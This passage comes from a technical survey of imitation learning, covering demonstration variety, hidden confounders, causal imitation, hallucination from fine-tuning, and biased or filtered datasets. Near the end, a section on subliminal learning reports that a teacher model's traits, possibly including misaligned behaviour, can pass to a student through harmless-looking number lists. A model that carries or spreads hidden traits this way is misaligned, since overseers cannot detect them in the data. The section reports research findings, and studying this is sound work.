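where each $\lambda_j$ is the variance along one independent direction in which the shapes of the paths differ, and $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of such directions. The first term rises when paths differ in more ways, and the second when they differ by more. In simulated cube stacking, nearly straight descents scored 2.90. Wide detours scored 3.67 when they came from random directions but only 3.00 when they all came from the same side.

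For policies trained from scratch, success rose and then fell as the demonstrations became more varied. Some variety helps a robot cope with starting positions that the demonstrations didn't include, but too much makes the choice of route ambiguous. With more demonstrations, the best amount of variety was smaller. For π0.5, which already had extensive training, success fell more or less steadily as variety increased.

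Tests on a real robot arm showed both patterns. On cube stacking, success peaked at a variety score of about 3.3. On two easier tasks, placing a toy in a basket and opening a drawer, more variety only lowered success. Luo and colleagues explain these results by how well the learner has mastered the task, since a better learner needs less variety and tolerates less. The results fit this explanation, but they didn't measure mastery independently, so it is hard to predict where the peak will lie for a new robot. They suggest training on uniform demonstrations first and adding variety only if the robot does badly.

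### Can a diversity score predict success?

Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, report strong correlations, from 0.74 to 1.00, between the diversity of a set of demonstrations and the success of a policy trained on it. They give every pair of demonstrations a similarity between 0 and 1, arrange the similarities in a matrix $K$, and compute

$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

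from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations.

$H$ ranges from zero, when all the demonstrations are identical, to $\ln n$, when they have nothing in common, so four demonstrations can score at most 1.39 and a hundred at most 4.61. Larger sets can therefore score higher because of their size alone, and the correlations come from sets of different sizes. Since policies usually improve with more data, a high correlation would appear even if diversity had no effect.

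Sirigiri and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing demonstrations selected to maximise $H$ with random selections of the same size. The diverse selections did consistently better on a simulated task of moving a can. On a task of fitting a square nut, the two performed about the same with few demonstrations, but with more, the diverse selections did slightly better when the demonstrators were skilled. On a harder two-armed task, the diverse selections were no better than random in small sets and slightly better in larger ones. On three of four real-robot tasks, a selected subset also beat the full dataset, which suggests that some of the omitted demonstrations were redundant or harmful.

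Xing and colleagues would not have found the problem with the ten viewpoints by using either diversity measure. The path-based measure doesn't use the images. The similarity-based measure can include them, but giving each task its own viewpoint makes the demonstrations less alike, which tends to raise the score. To find that kind of problem, an engineer has to check whether the viewpoint predicts the task.

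## Information the demonstrators had and the learner lacks

A learner that brakes for a dashboard light could have learned to brake for pedestrians instead, because the camera shows them. Sometimes the real cause is missing from the recordings. For example, a driver hears a horn from behind and speeds up, but the carmaker recorded only video. The horn signals danger behind the car. That danger is a *hidden confounder*, a variable that the learner can't see and that influences both the demonstrator's action and the outcome. Speeding up is wise if a lorry is about to hit the car, but otherwise it may not be.

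Choosing better inputs can cure causal confusion, as with the dashboard light, but a hidden confounder may leave no right input to choose.

### A coin that only the demonstrator sees

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) reduces the problem to a choice between two actions. A fair coin $U$ lands on 0 or 1, and an action $X$ earns a reward of 1 if it matches the coin and 0 if it doesn't. The demonstrator sees the coin and always matches it, but the recordings omit the coin.

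| Coin (hidden) | Action | Reward | Recordings out of 100, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 |

The learner sees each action about 50 times, so a perfect copy chooses between them at random. It wins half the time, while the demonstrator always won. No other policy does better without seeing the coin. If the learner plays 1 with probability $p$, it wins with probability

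$$\tfrac12\,p + \tfrac12\,(1-p) = \tfrac12$$

Each action makes up half of the data, so the visible recordings satisfy positivity, the condition that the demonstrators sometimes took each action. Recording the rewards as well would make things worse, because both actions would appear to win every time:

$$P(Y=1 \mid X=1) = 1 \qquad \text{but} \qquad P(Y=1 \mid \text{do}(X=1)) = \tfrac12$$

where $Y$ is the reward. A dynamics model trained on these recordings would make the same mistake.

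This problem remains even when the recordings cover the two empty rows of the table. Suppose the demonstrator misreads the coin 10% of the time, so the four rows hold 45, 5, 5 and 45 recordings. Each action then wins in 90% of its recordings, but choosing it without seeing the coin still wins only 50% of the time.

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, work out what such recordings can still establish. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the demonstrators chose action $x$ in a share $P(x \mid s)$ of their visits to state $s$, earning $\tilde R(s,x)$ on average. On the other visits, $x$ might have earned anything from 0 to 1. The average reward $R(s,x)$ from setting the action to $x$ therefore satisfies

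$$\tilde R(s,x)\,P(x \mid s) \;\le\; R(s,x) \;\le\; \tilde R(s,x)\,P(x \mid s) + 1 - P(x \mid s)$$

In the coin game, this range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the true value is 0.5. The range's width is $1 - P(x \mid s)$, which more recordings don't reduce. Ruan and colleagues prove that when hidden variables can influence both the reward and the next state, some environment would produce the same recordings but make every policy perform worse than the demonstrator. Guaranteeing that a learner can match the demonstrator therefore requires further assumptions.

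### When copying still works

Suppose a driver tosses a coin to choose between two equally fast lanes. A copier that chooses at random does just as well, because the coin influences the choice of lane but not the speed of either one. Zhang and colleagues give a general test for telling this coin from the harmful kind:

1. Draw a diagram of all the variables, including the hidden ones, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects.
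2. Erase the arrows that leave the action. Any remaining connection between the action and the reward comes from something other than the action's own effects.
3. Look for a set of the learner's inputs, $Z$, that blocks every remaining connection, so that the action and the reward are unrelated once $Z$ is known.
4. If there is such a set, copy the demonstrator's action frequencies given those inputs, $P(x \mid z)$, and ignore the rest.

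This policy provably matches the demonstrator's rewards in every environment that fits the diagram. If no such set exists, the diagram alone can't guarantee a match.

In one driving example, drones film a motorway from above. The recordings show speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver watches. If the tail light also affects whether accelerating is a good idea, it links the driver's action to the reward, and the learner cannot block that link by conditioning on any of its inputs. If the tail light influenced only the driver's choice, the learner could imitate the driver from speeds and positions alone.

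The test can also reject an input that looks useful. In another version, the recordings show whether a car on the left is braking. That car responds to both the tail light and the weather, which is hidden and affects the outcome. A copier that uses the left-hand car as a stand-in for the tail light will therefore react to the weather, which the driver did not do. In a simulation, the copier that ignored the left-hand car almost exactly reproduced the driver's distribution of rewards, with a distance of 0.0018 between the two distributions. The distance was 0.2937 for the copier that used the left-hand car.

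A learner can sometimes match the demonstrator even when the diagram fails the test, because the test ignores the actual frequencies. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the action affects the outcome only through a recorded intermediate step, so the learner can calculate what each action achieves despite the hidden variable. The demonstrator succeeds 82% of the time, and the learner can match that rate by always choosing one particular action, without knowing what the demonstrator knew.

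*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies a version of the test to simulated robots walking through mazes. A four-legged robot walks in a hidden wind. The expert sees which way the robot's body faces, while the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. For a two-legged robot, hidden tremors disturb a vibration sensor. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal.

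| Task | Expert | Cloning with every input | Cloning without the disturbed sensor | Better of two new methods, also without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four legs, medium maze | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 |
| Four legs, large maze | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 58.9 |
| Two legs, medium maze | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 |
| Two legs, large maze | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The new methods also train in the environment, which helps with the errors that build up over a long walk. The researchers tested the policies after changing the distribution of the wind and tremors. Before that change, three other methods had scored about as well with the disturbed sensor as without it, so testing only under the original conditions would have missed the problem. Leaving out the sensor removes a misleading input but doesn't restore information about which way the robot faces. Someone also has to supply a correct diagram.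 *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a simulation in which cloning based on this kind of test matched the expert and plain cloning didn't, but there too the researchers knew the diagram.

### Instruments for separating intention from disturbance

Some hidden influences are unknown even to the demonstrator. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2026) gives the example of a drone pilot who turns to avoid a no-fly zone marked on a map, while the wind pushes the drone about. If the recordings include neither the map nor the wind, both are hidden confounders, but the learner should try to reproduce the turn and ignore the wind's effect on the drone.

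An *instrumental variable* can help with the push. This is a recorded quantity that shifts the learner's inputs, is unrelated to the hidden influence, and affects the action only through those inputs. Suppose a pilot aims to correct half of any sideways drift $s$. The drift is $s = z + u$, where $z$ is left over from several seconds ago and $u$ comes from the present gust. The two are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. The gust also pushes the drone's recorded movement, which is

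$$a = -0.5s + u$$

Fitting the movement to the drift in the ordinary way gives a slope of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a,s)}{\operatorname{Var}(s)} = -0.5 + \frac{1}{2} = 0$$

so the copier concludes that the pilot never corrects for drift. Using the earlier drift $z$ as an instrument gives the right answer:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a,z)}{\operatorname{Cov}(s,z)} = -0.5$$

Shao and colleagues use everything recorded up to $k$ steps earlier as the instrument. They assume that disturbances $k$ steps apart are independent, and that a disturbance simply adds to the intended action and averages zero. The policy they want, $\pi_h$, then satisfies

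$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\bigr] = 0$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$. They first train a model to generate possible continuations of each earlier history, then train the policy on those continuations. This breaks the link between the present disturbance and the inputs. The history also gives the policy clues about what the demonstrator knew, such as the location of the no-fly zone.

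One test used simulated airline pricing, with 40 recordings of 500 steps each. The experts knew about seasonal demand, but neither they nor the learner knew the current operating costs, which also affected prices. Plain cloning did little better than a random policy, and giving it the history didn't help. An earlier instrumental-variable method that ignored the history did better, and the new method came closest to the expert. The methods ranked similarly on three simulated robots that had to match a changing target speed, which was missing from the recordings.

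The new method's advantage shrank as the disturbances lasted longer. In the pricing task, it did about as well as the earlier instrument method when disturbances lasted 20 steps, because prices from 20 steps ago reveal little about present demand. The researchers acknowledge that it is generally impossible to verify $k$ from the data, and that the additive assumption often fails in healthcare.

The policy is also limited because it approximates the demonstrators' average action given the history, which may be an action no demonstrator would take. If some pilots pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the average may be to fly straight at it.

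Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, try to find a valid instrument from the recordings. Earlier methods used the previous state, which is valid only if a disturbance influences no more than two successive actions, but a disturbance such as a driver's distraction may last longer. Their test uses a past state as an instrument to estimate the policy, then checks whether the part of the action that the estimate doesn't explain is independent of that past state. A valid instrument always passes given unlimited data, but an invalid one can also pass, for instance if the system is linear and all the noise is Gaussian.

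On three simulated control tasks, with disturbances lasting three to seven steps, the test usually found a valid instrument once it had enough recordings, and its accuracy then exceeded 80% for every noise distribution tested. The resulting policies beat plain cloning and the earlier instrument methods, even in versions of the tasks without a hidden confounder, so removing the confounding can't fully explain their advantage.

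### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A sequence model predicts the next item from everything that came before, and an engineer can use it as a policy by having it carry out the actions it predicts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes an error this can cause. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and a demonstrator who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on the recordings correctly learns that the opened box contains the prize. If it then picks a box at random and predicts what is inside, it again predicts a prize with certainty. This is a mistake because the demonstrator's choice was based on knowing where the prize was, and the model's choice is not.

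Let $\theta$ be the hidden variable and $o$ the observed result. After a demonstrator's action, the right way to update the probabilities is

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

After the learner's own action, the middle factor has to go:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

Ortega and colleagues show the difference with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the learner tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, change by a factor of

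$$\frac{0.6}{0.1} \times \frac{0.25}{0.75} = 2$$

A loss raises the probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to 33%. Without the first fraction, the probability falls to about 8%. In three runs of twenty rounds, the uncorrected learner settled on a wrong machine twice. The corrected learner was playing the best machine nearly every time by the end of all three runs.

Ortega and colleagues train a learner to make this correction by letting it act while an expert who knows $\theta$ gives the action they would have taken at each step. Training makes the expert's action more probable, but the history continues with the learner's own action. DAgger also has an expert label the states the learner reaches, but for a different reason. DAgger loses its advantage if the learner can predict the expert perfectly, whereas the error Ortega and colleagues address remains however large the model or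 dataset is.

Recordings alone can't generally supply the training signal. If the demonstrator opened box 1 and the learner opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next. Switching to a recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize may have been in a different place. The learner also needs assumptions about what the hidden variable, here the prize's location, could be. The error from using recordings alone is negligible when the observations already reveal the hidden variable, as when a robot can see which task it has to do.

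Interaction helps on the slot machines because the best machine stays the same, so the learner can gradually identify it from the results. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2024) uses demonstrations to speed this up. In its example, a teacher adapts to each pupil's learning style, but the records omit that style. The learner can't infer a new pupil's style from the demonstrations, but it can infer which ways of teaching are right for at least some pupils. It starts with those and adjusts its choices based on the rewards it receives. In several kinds of simulated task, this method outperformed cloning, learning from scratch and existing combinations of the two.

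Learning by trial works only if the hidden variable stays the same between tries. Balazadeh and colleagues point out that any learner chooses wrongly half the time when there are two actions and the context is redrawn at random every episode. In the coin game, one try would be enough if the coin were left as it fell, but earlier tries wouldn't help after a new toss.

### Answers from better-informed writers

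People who write training answers for a language model often have information that the model lacks. Suppose they supply the birthdays of hundreds of obscure chemists who were absent from its earlier training data. When asked about another such chemist, the model minimises its expected loss by giving each date a probability of about 1/365 and "I don't know" a probability of zero, because no writer gave that answer. It will then state a date, which will nearly always be wrong.

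*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* tests this account most directly. The 2024 paper describes training several copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that differed only in the answers attached to unfamiliar questions. A copy trained to give substantive answers to these questions made more errors as test questions became less familiar. A copy trained to answer them with "I don't know" gave that reply more often instead. A third copy saw equally many "I don't know" answers, but its replies didn't vary with familiarity, so the effect depended on which questions had that answer in training, and not just on how many did.

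*Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) varied which model wrote the training answers. Small models gave more wrong answers to new questions after training on answers from larger models. This fits the hypothesis, although larger models' answers may differ in other ways, such as style and length.

More recent experiments mostly measure a different kind of damage. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about some invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about those people and others it hadn't been taught about. When every training question of one type, such as what someone studied, was about unknown people, the model's accuracy on that type fell by more than half, even for people it knew about. A small number of questions about unknown people did much more harm if the training included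 no questions of the same type about known people.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation based on copying, which they credit to John Schulman and others, against two others. Fine-tuning on a mixture of known and unknown facts lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 percentage points. They then trained models on the countries of up to a million invented places. Accuracy on known facts fell by as much as 39 points when the names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", but by no more than 4 when the names were random codes.

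The two sets of names gave the model equal practice in answering questions whose answers it couldn't have known, so copying that habit doesn't explain the difference. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar ones already in the network. But they count an answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Their results are therefore good evidence about why models lose facts, but provide little evidence about why a model answers when it never knew the fact, which the 2024 experiment with "I don't know" measured.

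The habit begins before fine-tuning. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models trained from scratch on invented biographies began making confident errors about unseen people during this initial training. This fits the account, since a biography also comes from someone who knows the facts. The models were less confident in these errors than in answers about people they had seen, so their probabilities carried some information about what they knew.

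*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives another reason why guessing persists. Most benchmarks mark answers as either right or wrong. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who select models by these scores favour guessing. Both explanations can be true, but better demonstrations would fix only the first.

The 2024 result suggests writing demonstration answers based on what the learner knows, rather than what the writer knows. This requires testing the model first. Kaplan and colleagues sorted known facts from unknown ones by asking each question 20 times with different examples in the prompt. A developer could do the same and write "I don't know" for the questions the model never gets right, but would have to repeat the sorting for a model that knows different facts.

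## Whose behaviour is recorded and which recordings are kept

Even when a learner sees everything its demonstrators saw, what it learns depends on who they were and which of their recordings someone kept. Suppose three-quarters of the carmaker's dry-road recordings come from experienced drivers, who brake hard 10% of the time, and the rest come from new drivers, who brake hard 50% of the time. A copier trained on all of them brakes hard 20% of the time, a rate that matches neither group.

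With unlimited recordings, behaviour cloning learns

$$\pi_D(a \mid s) = \sum_i w_i(s)\,\pi_i(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the policy of group $i$ and $w_i(s)$ is that group's share of the recordings in state $s$. Nobody has to choose these weights, because they follow from how much each group happened to record.

Combining good policies can produce a bad one. For example, when a box falls off a lorry, half the drivers might swerve without braking while the other half brake hard and stay in lane, and everyone avoids the box. A learner that chooses its steering and braking separately will swerve half the time and brake hard half the time, so in a quarter of cases it does neither and hits the box, and in another quarter it does both and may skid. If it was trained to minimise squared error, it will make half a swerve and brake half as hard every time.

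A policy that chooses steering and braking together can avoid this. In *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) note that policies that can represent several distinct choices work better with such data. They also found that in several datasets recorded from people, policies were often worse when actions in the same state were less consistent.

### Rare behaviours in unbalanced datasets

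Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, work out what happens when one simple policy has to cover several behaviours. Their policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$ and on average responds to a state $s$ with the action $\theta s$. If behaviour $i$ calls for the value $\theta_i$ and makes up a share $\rho_i$ of the data, and the states are on the same scale, training gives

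$$\theta = \sum_i \rho_i \theta_i$$

Suppose drivers on a motorway turn the wheel 0.2 degrees for each centimetre they are off-centre, and drivers in narrow streets turn it 1 degree. If 90% of the data comes from motorways, a learner that fits a single ratio to all of it turns the wheel 0.28 degrees per centimetre, which is far too little for the streets. Giving both behaviours equal weight raises this to 0.6, which is three times the right amount for the motorway. A policy with only one ratio can't get both right under any weighting.

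A neural network can learn both behaviours if it can tell the roads apart, but each behaviour's share of the data, $\rho_i$, still matters. When training stops at an average loss $L$, the loss on behaviour $i$ can be as high as $L/\rho_i$. With $L = 0.02$, this limit is about 0.022 for a behaviour that makes up 90% of the data and 0.2 for one that makes up 10%. The loss on the rare behaviour may be lower than its limit, but we can't tell from the average loss alone.

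Parekh and colleagues tested the effect of unbalanced demonstrations on a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm picked up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. The balanced dataset had 21 demonstrations for each position, and the unbalanced ones had 9 for one position and 27 for each of the others. In another task, a light indicated whether to open a drawer or move a slider. The balanced dataset had 15 demonstrations of each action, and the unbalanced ones had 10 of one and 20 of the other. Success at the under-represented behaviour fell significantly in all five comparisons.

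The unbalanced datasets also contained fewer examples of the rare behaviour, so those comparisons can't show that its share of the data mattered. A further experiment provides better evidence: giving every behaviour equal weight in the loss raised success on both tasks without adding any recordings.

Equal weights aren't always right, though. Throwing a ball at a moving target is harder to learn than dropping it into a large bin, and needs more precision. One alternative sets a target loss for each behaviour and keeps raising the weight of the behaviour whose loss is furthest above its target. The learner neglects the bin if the target for throwing is impossibly low, and neglects throwing if that target is too high. Parekh and colleagues propose estimating the best achievable loss for each behaviour during training and using that as the target.

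### When a copier can beat its demonstrators

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a learner that exactly reproduces the mixture of its demonstrators' behaviour can't score higher than the best demonstrator, because an average of several scores can't exceed the highest of them. The proof covers single decisions and assumes that all the demonstrators contribute equally in every situation.

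The copier can do better by favouring the likeliest action. Language models have a setting for this called temperature, $\tau$, which usually changes the learned probabilities to

$$p_\tau(a \mid s) \propto p(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}$$

At $\tau = 1$ nothing changes, and as $\tau$ approaches 0 the copier nearly always picks the most likely action, which is in effect the one most common among its demonstrators.

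Take three judges who answer yes-or-no questions and are each wrong 30% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong with probability

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

so a copier that follows the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time and beats all three. Recording the same judges again won't help if they repeat their answers, but two more independent judges would lower the figure to 16.3%.

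Majority voting amplifies a mistake that most people share. If 60% of drivers roll through stop signs, a learner that reproduces how often they do it will roll through 60% of the time, while a learner that always picks the most common action will roll through every stop sign.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training networks with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in online chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. With the temperature near zero, the networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 played at a level of around 1500. The network with a limit of 1500 didn't exceed it.

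Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but the gains were concentrated in certain positions and exceeded 5 points in some. We would expect this if weak players blunder in different ways and the good move often remains the most common.

To explain the third network, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Moves did vary less in the dataset with the higher limit, but the researchers could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. They also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a network can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

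### Two other routes past the demonstrators

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of voting *skill denoising* and describes two other ways a model can outperform every demonstrator. *Skill selection* relies on different people knowing different things, and *skill generalisation* combines what they know. The researchers tested all three with simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places, so that the models couldn't already know the answers.

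| Route | What the data must contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Experts who write about the same things and make unrelated errors | Over 80% accuracy from 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts |
| Selection | Experts who write more about what they know than about what they don't | Nearly perfect accuracy, given enough experts, even when each knew 1% of the facts |
| Generalisation | Knowledge that combines in a regular way, with examples of combining it | 34% accuracy on questions that no expert could answer |

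The experts were wrong 80% of the time, but their wrong answers differed, so the correct answer was still the most common. If they had all held the same false belief, the model would have learned it.

Selection doesn't need a low temperature. Suppose northern drivers choose well in 90% of icy events and 40% of motorway events, and southern drivers do the reverse. If the two kinds of event are equally common, each group chooses well 65% of the time. Now let each group supply 90% of the recordings of the conditions it handles well. A faithful copier then chooses well in

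$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 85\%$$

of events of either kind. This doesn't contradict the proof about averages, which assumed that everyone contributes equally in every situation. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues show that selection can work only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\bigr] > 0$$

where $r_a(x)$ is how well expert $a$ does on question $x$ and $g_a(x)$ is that expert's share of the data on it. On average, whoever is better at something has to supply more of the data about it. The condition fails if confident amateurs write most of the text on a subject.

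Generalisation is harder when it requires combining facts from different experts. One expert may know who founded a company and another may know where that person was born, but neither knows where the company's founder was born. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. Varying the wording of the individual facts raised the model's accuracy to 37%. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate answer first, because each step then required only a fact that one of the experts knew.

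### Keeping only the successes

Developers of AI agents often keep a recording only if the agent completed its task. Suppose an agent makes 500 attempts at hard tasks, of which 10% succeed, and 500 at easy tasks, of which 90% succeed. The developers keep 50 recordings of hard tasks and 450 of easy ones, so hard tasks make up half of the attempts but a tenth of the training data.

Filtering also changes which actions the learner copies in a given situation, and this usually helps. Among the successes,

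$$\pi_{\text{kept}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_D(a \mid s)\,P(\text{success} \mid s, a)$$

This is why a copier trained only on the successful stops would do better than the drivers in the earlier example of stopping before a crossing.

A developer can keep the improved choices without losing the hard tasks by collecting the same number of successes for each task. This requires many attempts, about 111 for 100 successes at an easy task and 1,000 at a hard one. Weighting the few hard successes more heavily requires no extra attempts, but the data will still show only the methods used in those successes.

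Filtering can make a student outperform its teacher if each attempt is scored accurately enough. In *LLM4Cov*, a 4-billion-parameter student model learned to write programs that test hardware designs. For the student's weakest drafts, the training data kept whichever revision most increased the amount of the design tested. The student passed 69.2% of the benchmark, 5.3 percentage points more than its much larger teacher. A simulator scored every revision, so the student learned from information beyond the teacher's judgement.

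### Giving failed attempts a different goal

A failed attempt at one task is sometimes a good demonstration of another. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searches seven suppliers and picks one slightly over the price limit. The agent has failed the task, but its comparison of the suppliers is complete and correct.

According to Ding, standard training pipelines discard 60% to 75% of an agent's runs. AgentHER recovers many of them:

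1. Classify each failure, and drop runs with serious reasoning errors.
2. List what the agent actually achieved.
3. Have a language model write a request that the run would have satisfied.
4. Have a different language model check that the run really does satisfy it.

Relabelling changes the request attached to a run but not the actions. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, human raters judged about 97% of the new requests valid. Across four models, adding the relabelled runs to the successes raised scores on new WebArena tasks by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points over training on successes alone. On ToolBench, which tests software tool use, the gain was 7.6 to 11.4 points.

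The relabelled dataset was also several times larger, but the extra volume alone doesn't explain the gain. Models trained on the same failures with their original requests scored 12 to 18 points below AgentHER, so it mattered that the requests matched the actions.

However, relabelling doesn't supply demonstrations of the original hard task. A run that went over the price limit can teach an agent to compare suppliers, but not to stay within a limit. If every run went over the limit, the relabelled dataset still has no example of staying within it, and the agent needs demonstrations of recovery or a better demonstrator to learn this.

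### Whose opinions a language model repeats

Text is recorded behaviour too, and some people write much more of it than others. If 20% of a population holds an opinion but writes 60% of the text about it, a learner that matches the proportions in the text will produce that opinion 60% of the time. A learner that always chooses the most likely answer will produce it every time.

*Speak vs. Know* (2026) reviews studies that compared language models' answers with public surveys. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that the answers over-represented some American demographic groups and under-represented others. Later work found similar distortions across countries. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group reduces these distortions but does not eliminate them.

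*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the entire demographic identity in a prompt and compared the model's answers with Pew Research Center surveys. The change moved the answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably towards the group's real views. If an estimate was 20 percentage points off, it would move by less than 0.4 points. Racial identities had the weakest effect, so simulated opinions are least trustworthy for the groups most at risk from their misuse.

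If a group splits 60 to 40 on a question, a model that always gives the majority's answer leaves out two people in five. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) therefore scores models on the whole spread of answers within each group. It also compares models before and after the further training that turns them into assistants. This comparison is useful because a finished assistant has learned both from the original text and from a much smaller set of people who wrote or rated its answers, and a survey of the assistant alone can't show which source its opinions came from.

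### When one model writes all the demonstrations

Developers increasingly have a single teacher model write all of a student model's training text. The resulting data is consistent, but it records only one model's behaviour, and whether the student can avoid repeating the teacher's mistakes depends on the kind of mistake.

Suppose a teacher answers 30% of questions incorrectly. If the errors are random slips, the right answer is still the teacher's most likely answer to every question. Zhang and colleagues prove that a student trained only on this teacher can then outperform it by sampling at a low temperature. If the teacher instead gets the same 30% of questions wrong every time, the student learns those errors as reliably as everything else. Collecting more answers from the same teacher won't reveal the errors, because the new answers will repeat them.

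Adding a second teacher helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the SciWorld experiments described earlier, a model of the environment trained on four agents' runs was on average more reliable for new agents than one trained on a single agent's runs. But teachers that all learned from similar text may share many habits, in which case they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated teachers would.

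### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

Students can also inherit traits that their training data doesn't seem to contain. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a teacher model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour could spread the same way, through data that looked harmless.

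The owl preference differs from ordinary sample bias because it depended on which model was learning. Recordings that omit hard braking on ice omit it for every learner, but Cloud and colleagues found the owl effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Since the numbers weren't an unrepresentative sample of opinions about owls, a more representative set of number lists wouldn't be an obvious cure. A more natural precaution would be to use a teacher built on a different base model from the student's.

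That condition may not always be necessary. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026. *Subliminal Learning*, a summary from DAIR.AI Academy, reports that the new version includes transfer between networks with different starting weights, in experiments on images of handwritten digits. Nature Asia adds that the mechanism is still unclear and that the traits tested were simple.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) connect the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common shortcut in fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, this means training 64,000 numbers at rank 8 instead of 16 million. A higher rank allows a more complicated addition.

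In one experiment, a teacher model that favoured wolves produced 10,000 lists of numbers, and any lists containing other text were removed. Before training on the remaining lists, the student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. With other animals too, the effect faded at high ranks and vanished when all the weights were trained. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. When the test omitted them, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in 12.9% of answers.

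Nief and colleagues suggest that a small addition reproduces the teacher's choice of digits by reproducing the preference that influenced it. A larger one can presumably match the digits in other ways. The effect therefore looks fragile in the models they could study, which were only those with public weights. Cloud and colleagues also found it reliably with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't disclose.

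### Telling aims from mistakes

Ideally, a learner would work out what its demonstrators were trying to do and leave out their mistakes. *Inverse reinforcement learning* attempts this by using someone's behaviour to infer a reward function, which scores each action in each state. Most methods assume that people choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often.

People also make systematic mistakes, and then the same behaviour has several explanations. A driver who always brakes gently on ice might be

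- trying to avoid a skid, and good at it;
- trying to stop as soon as possible, but wrong about how the brakes work on ice;
- trying to skid, and consistently doing the opposite of what that requires.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and bias. The argument runs as follows:

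1. The learner knows the person's policy $\pi$ in every state. It looks for a pair that explains it, with $p(R) = \pi$.
2. For any reward function at all, there is a planner that ignores it and outputs $\pi$. Every reward function therefore fits.
3. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. One of the simplest is a person who wants nothing and just follows $\pi$. Another is a person whose only wish, in every state, is to do exactly what they did.
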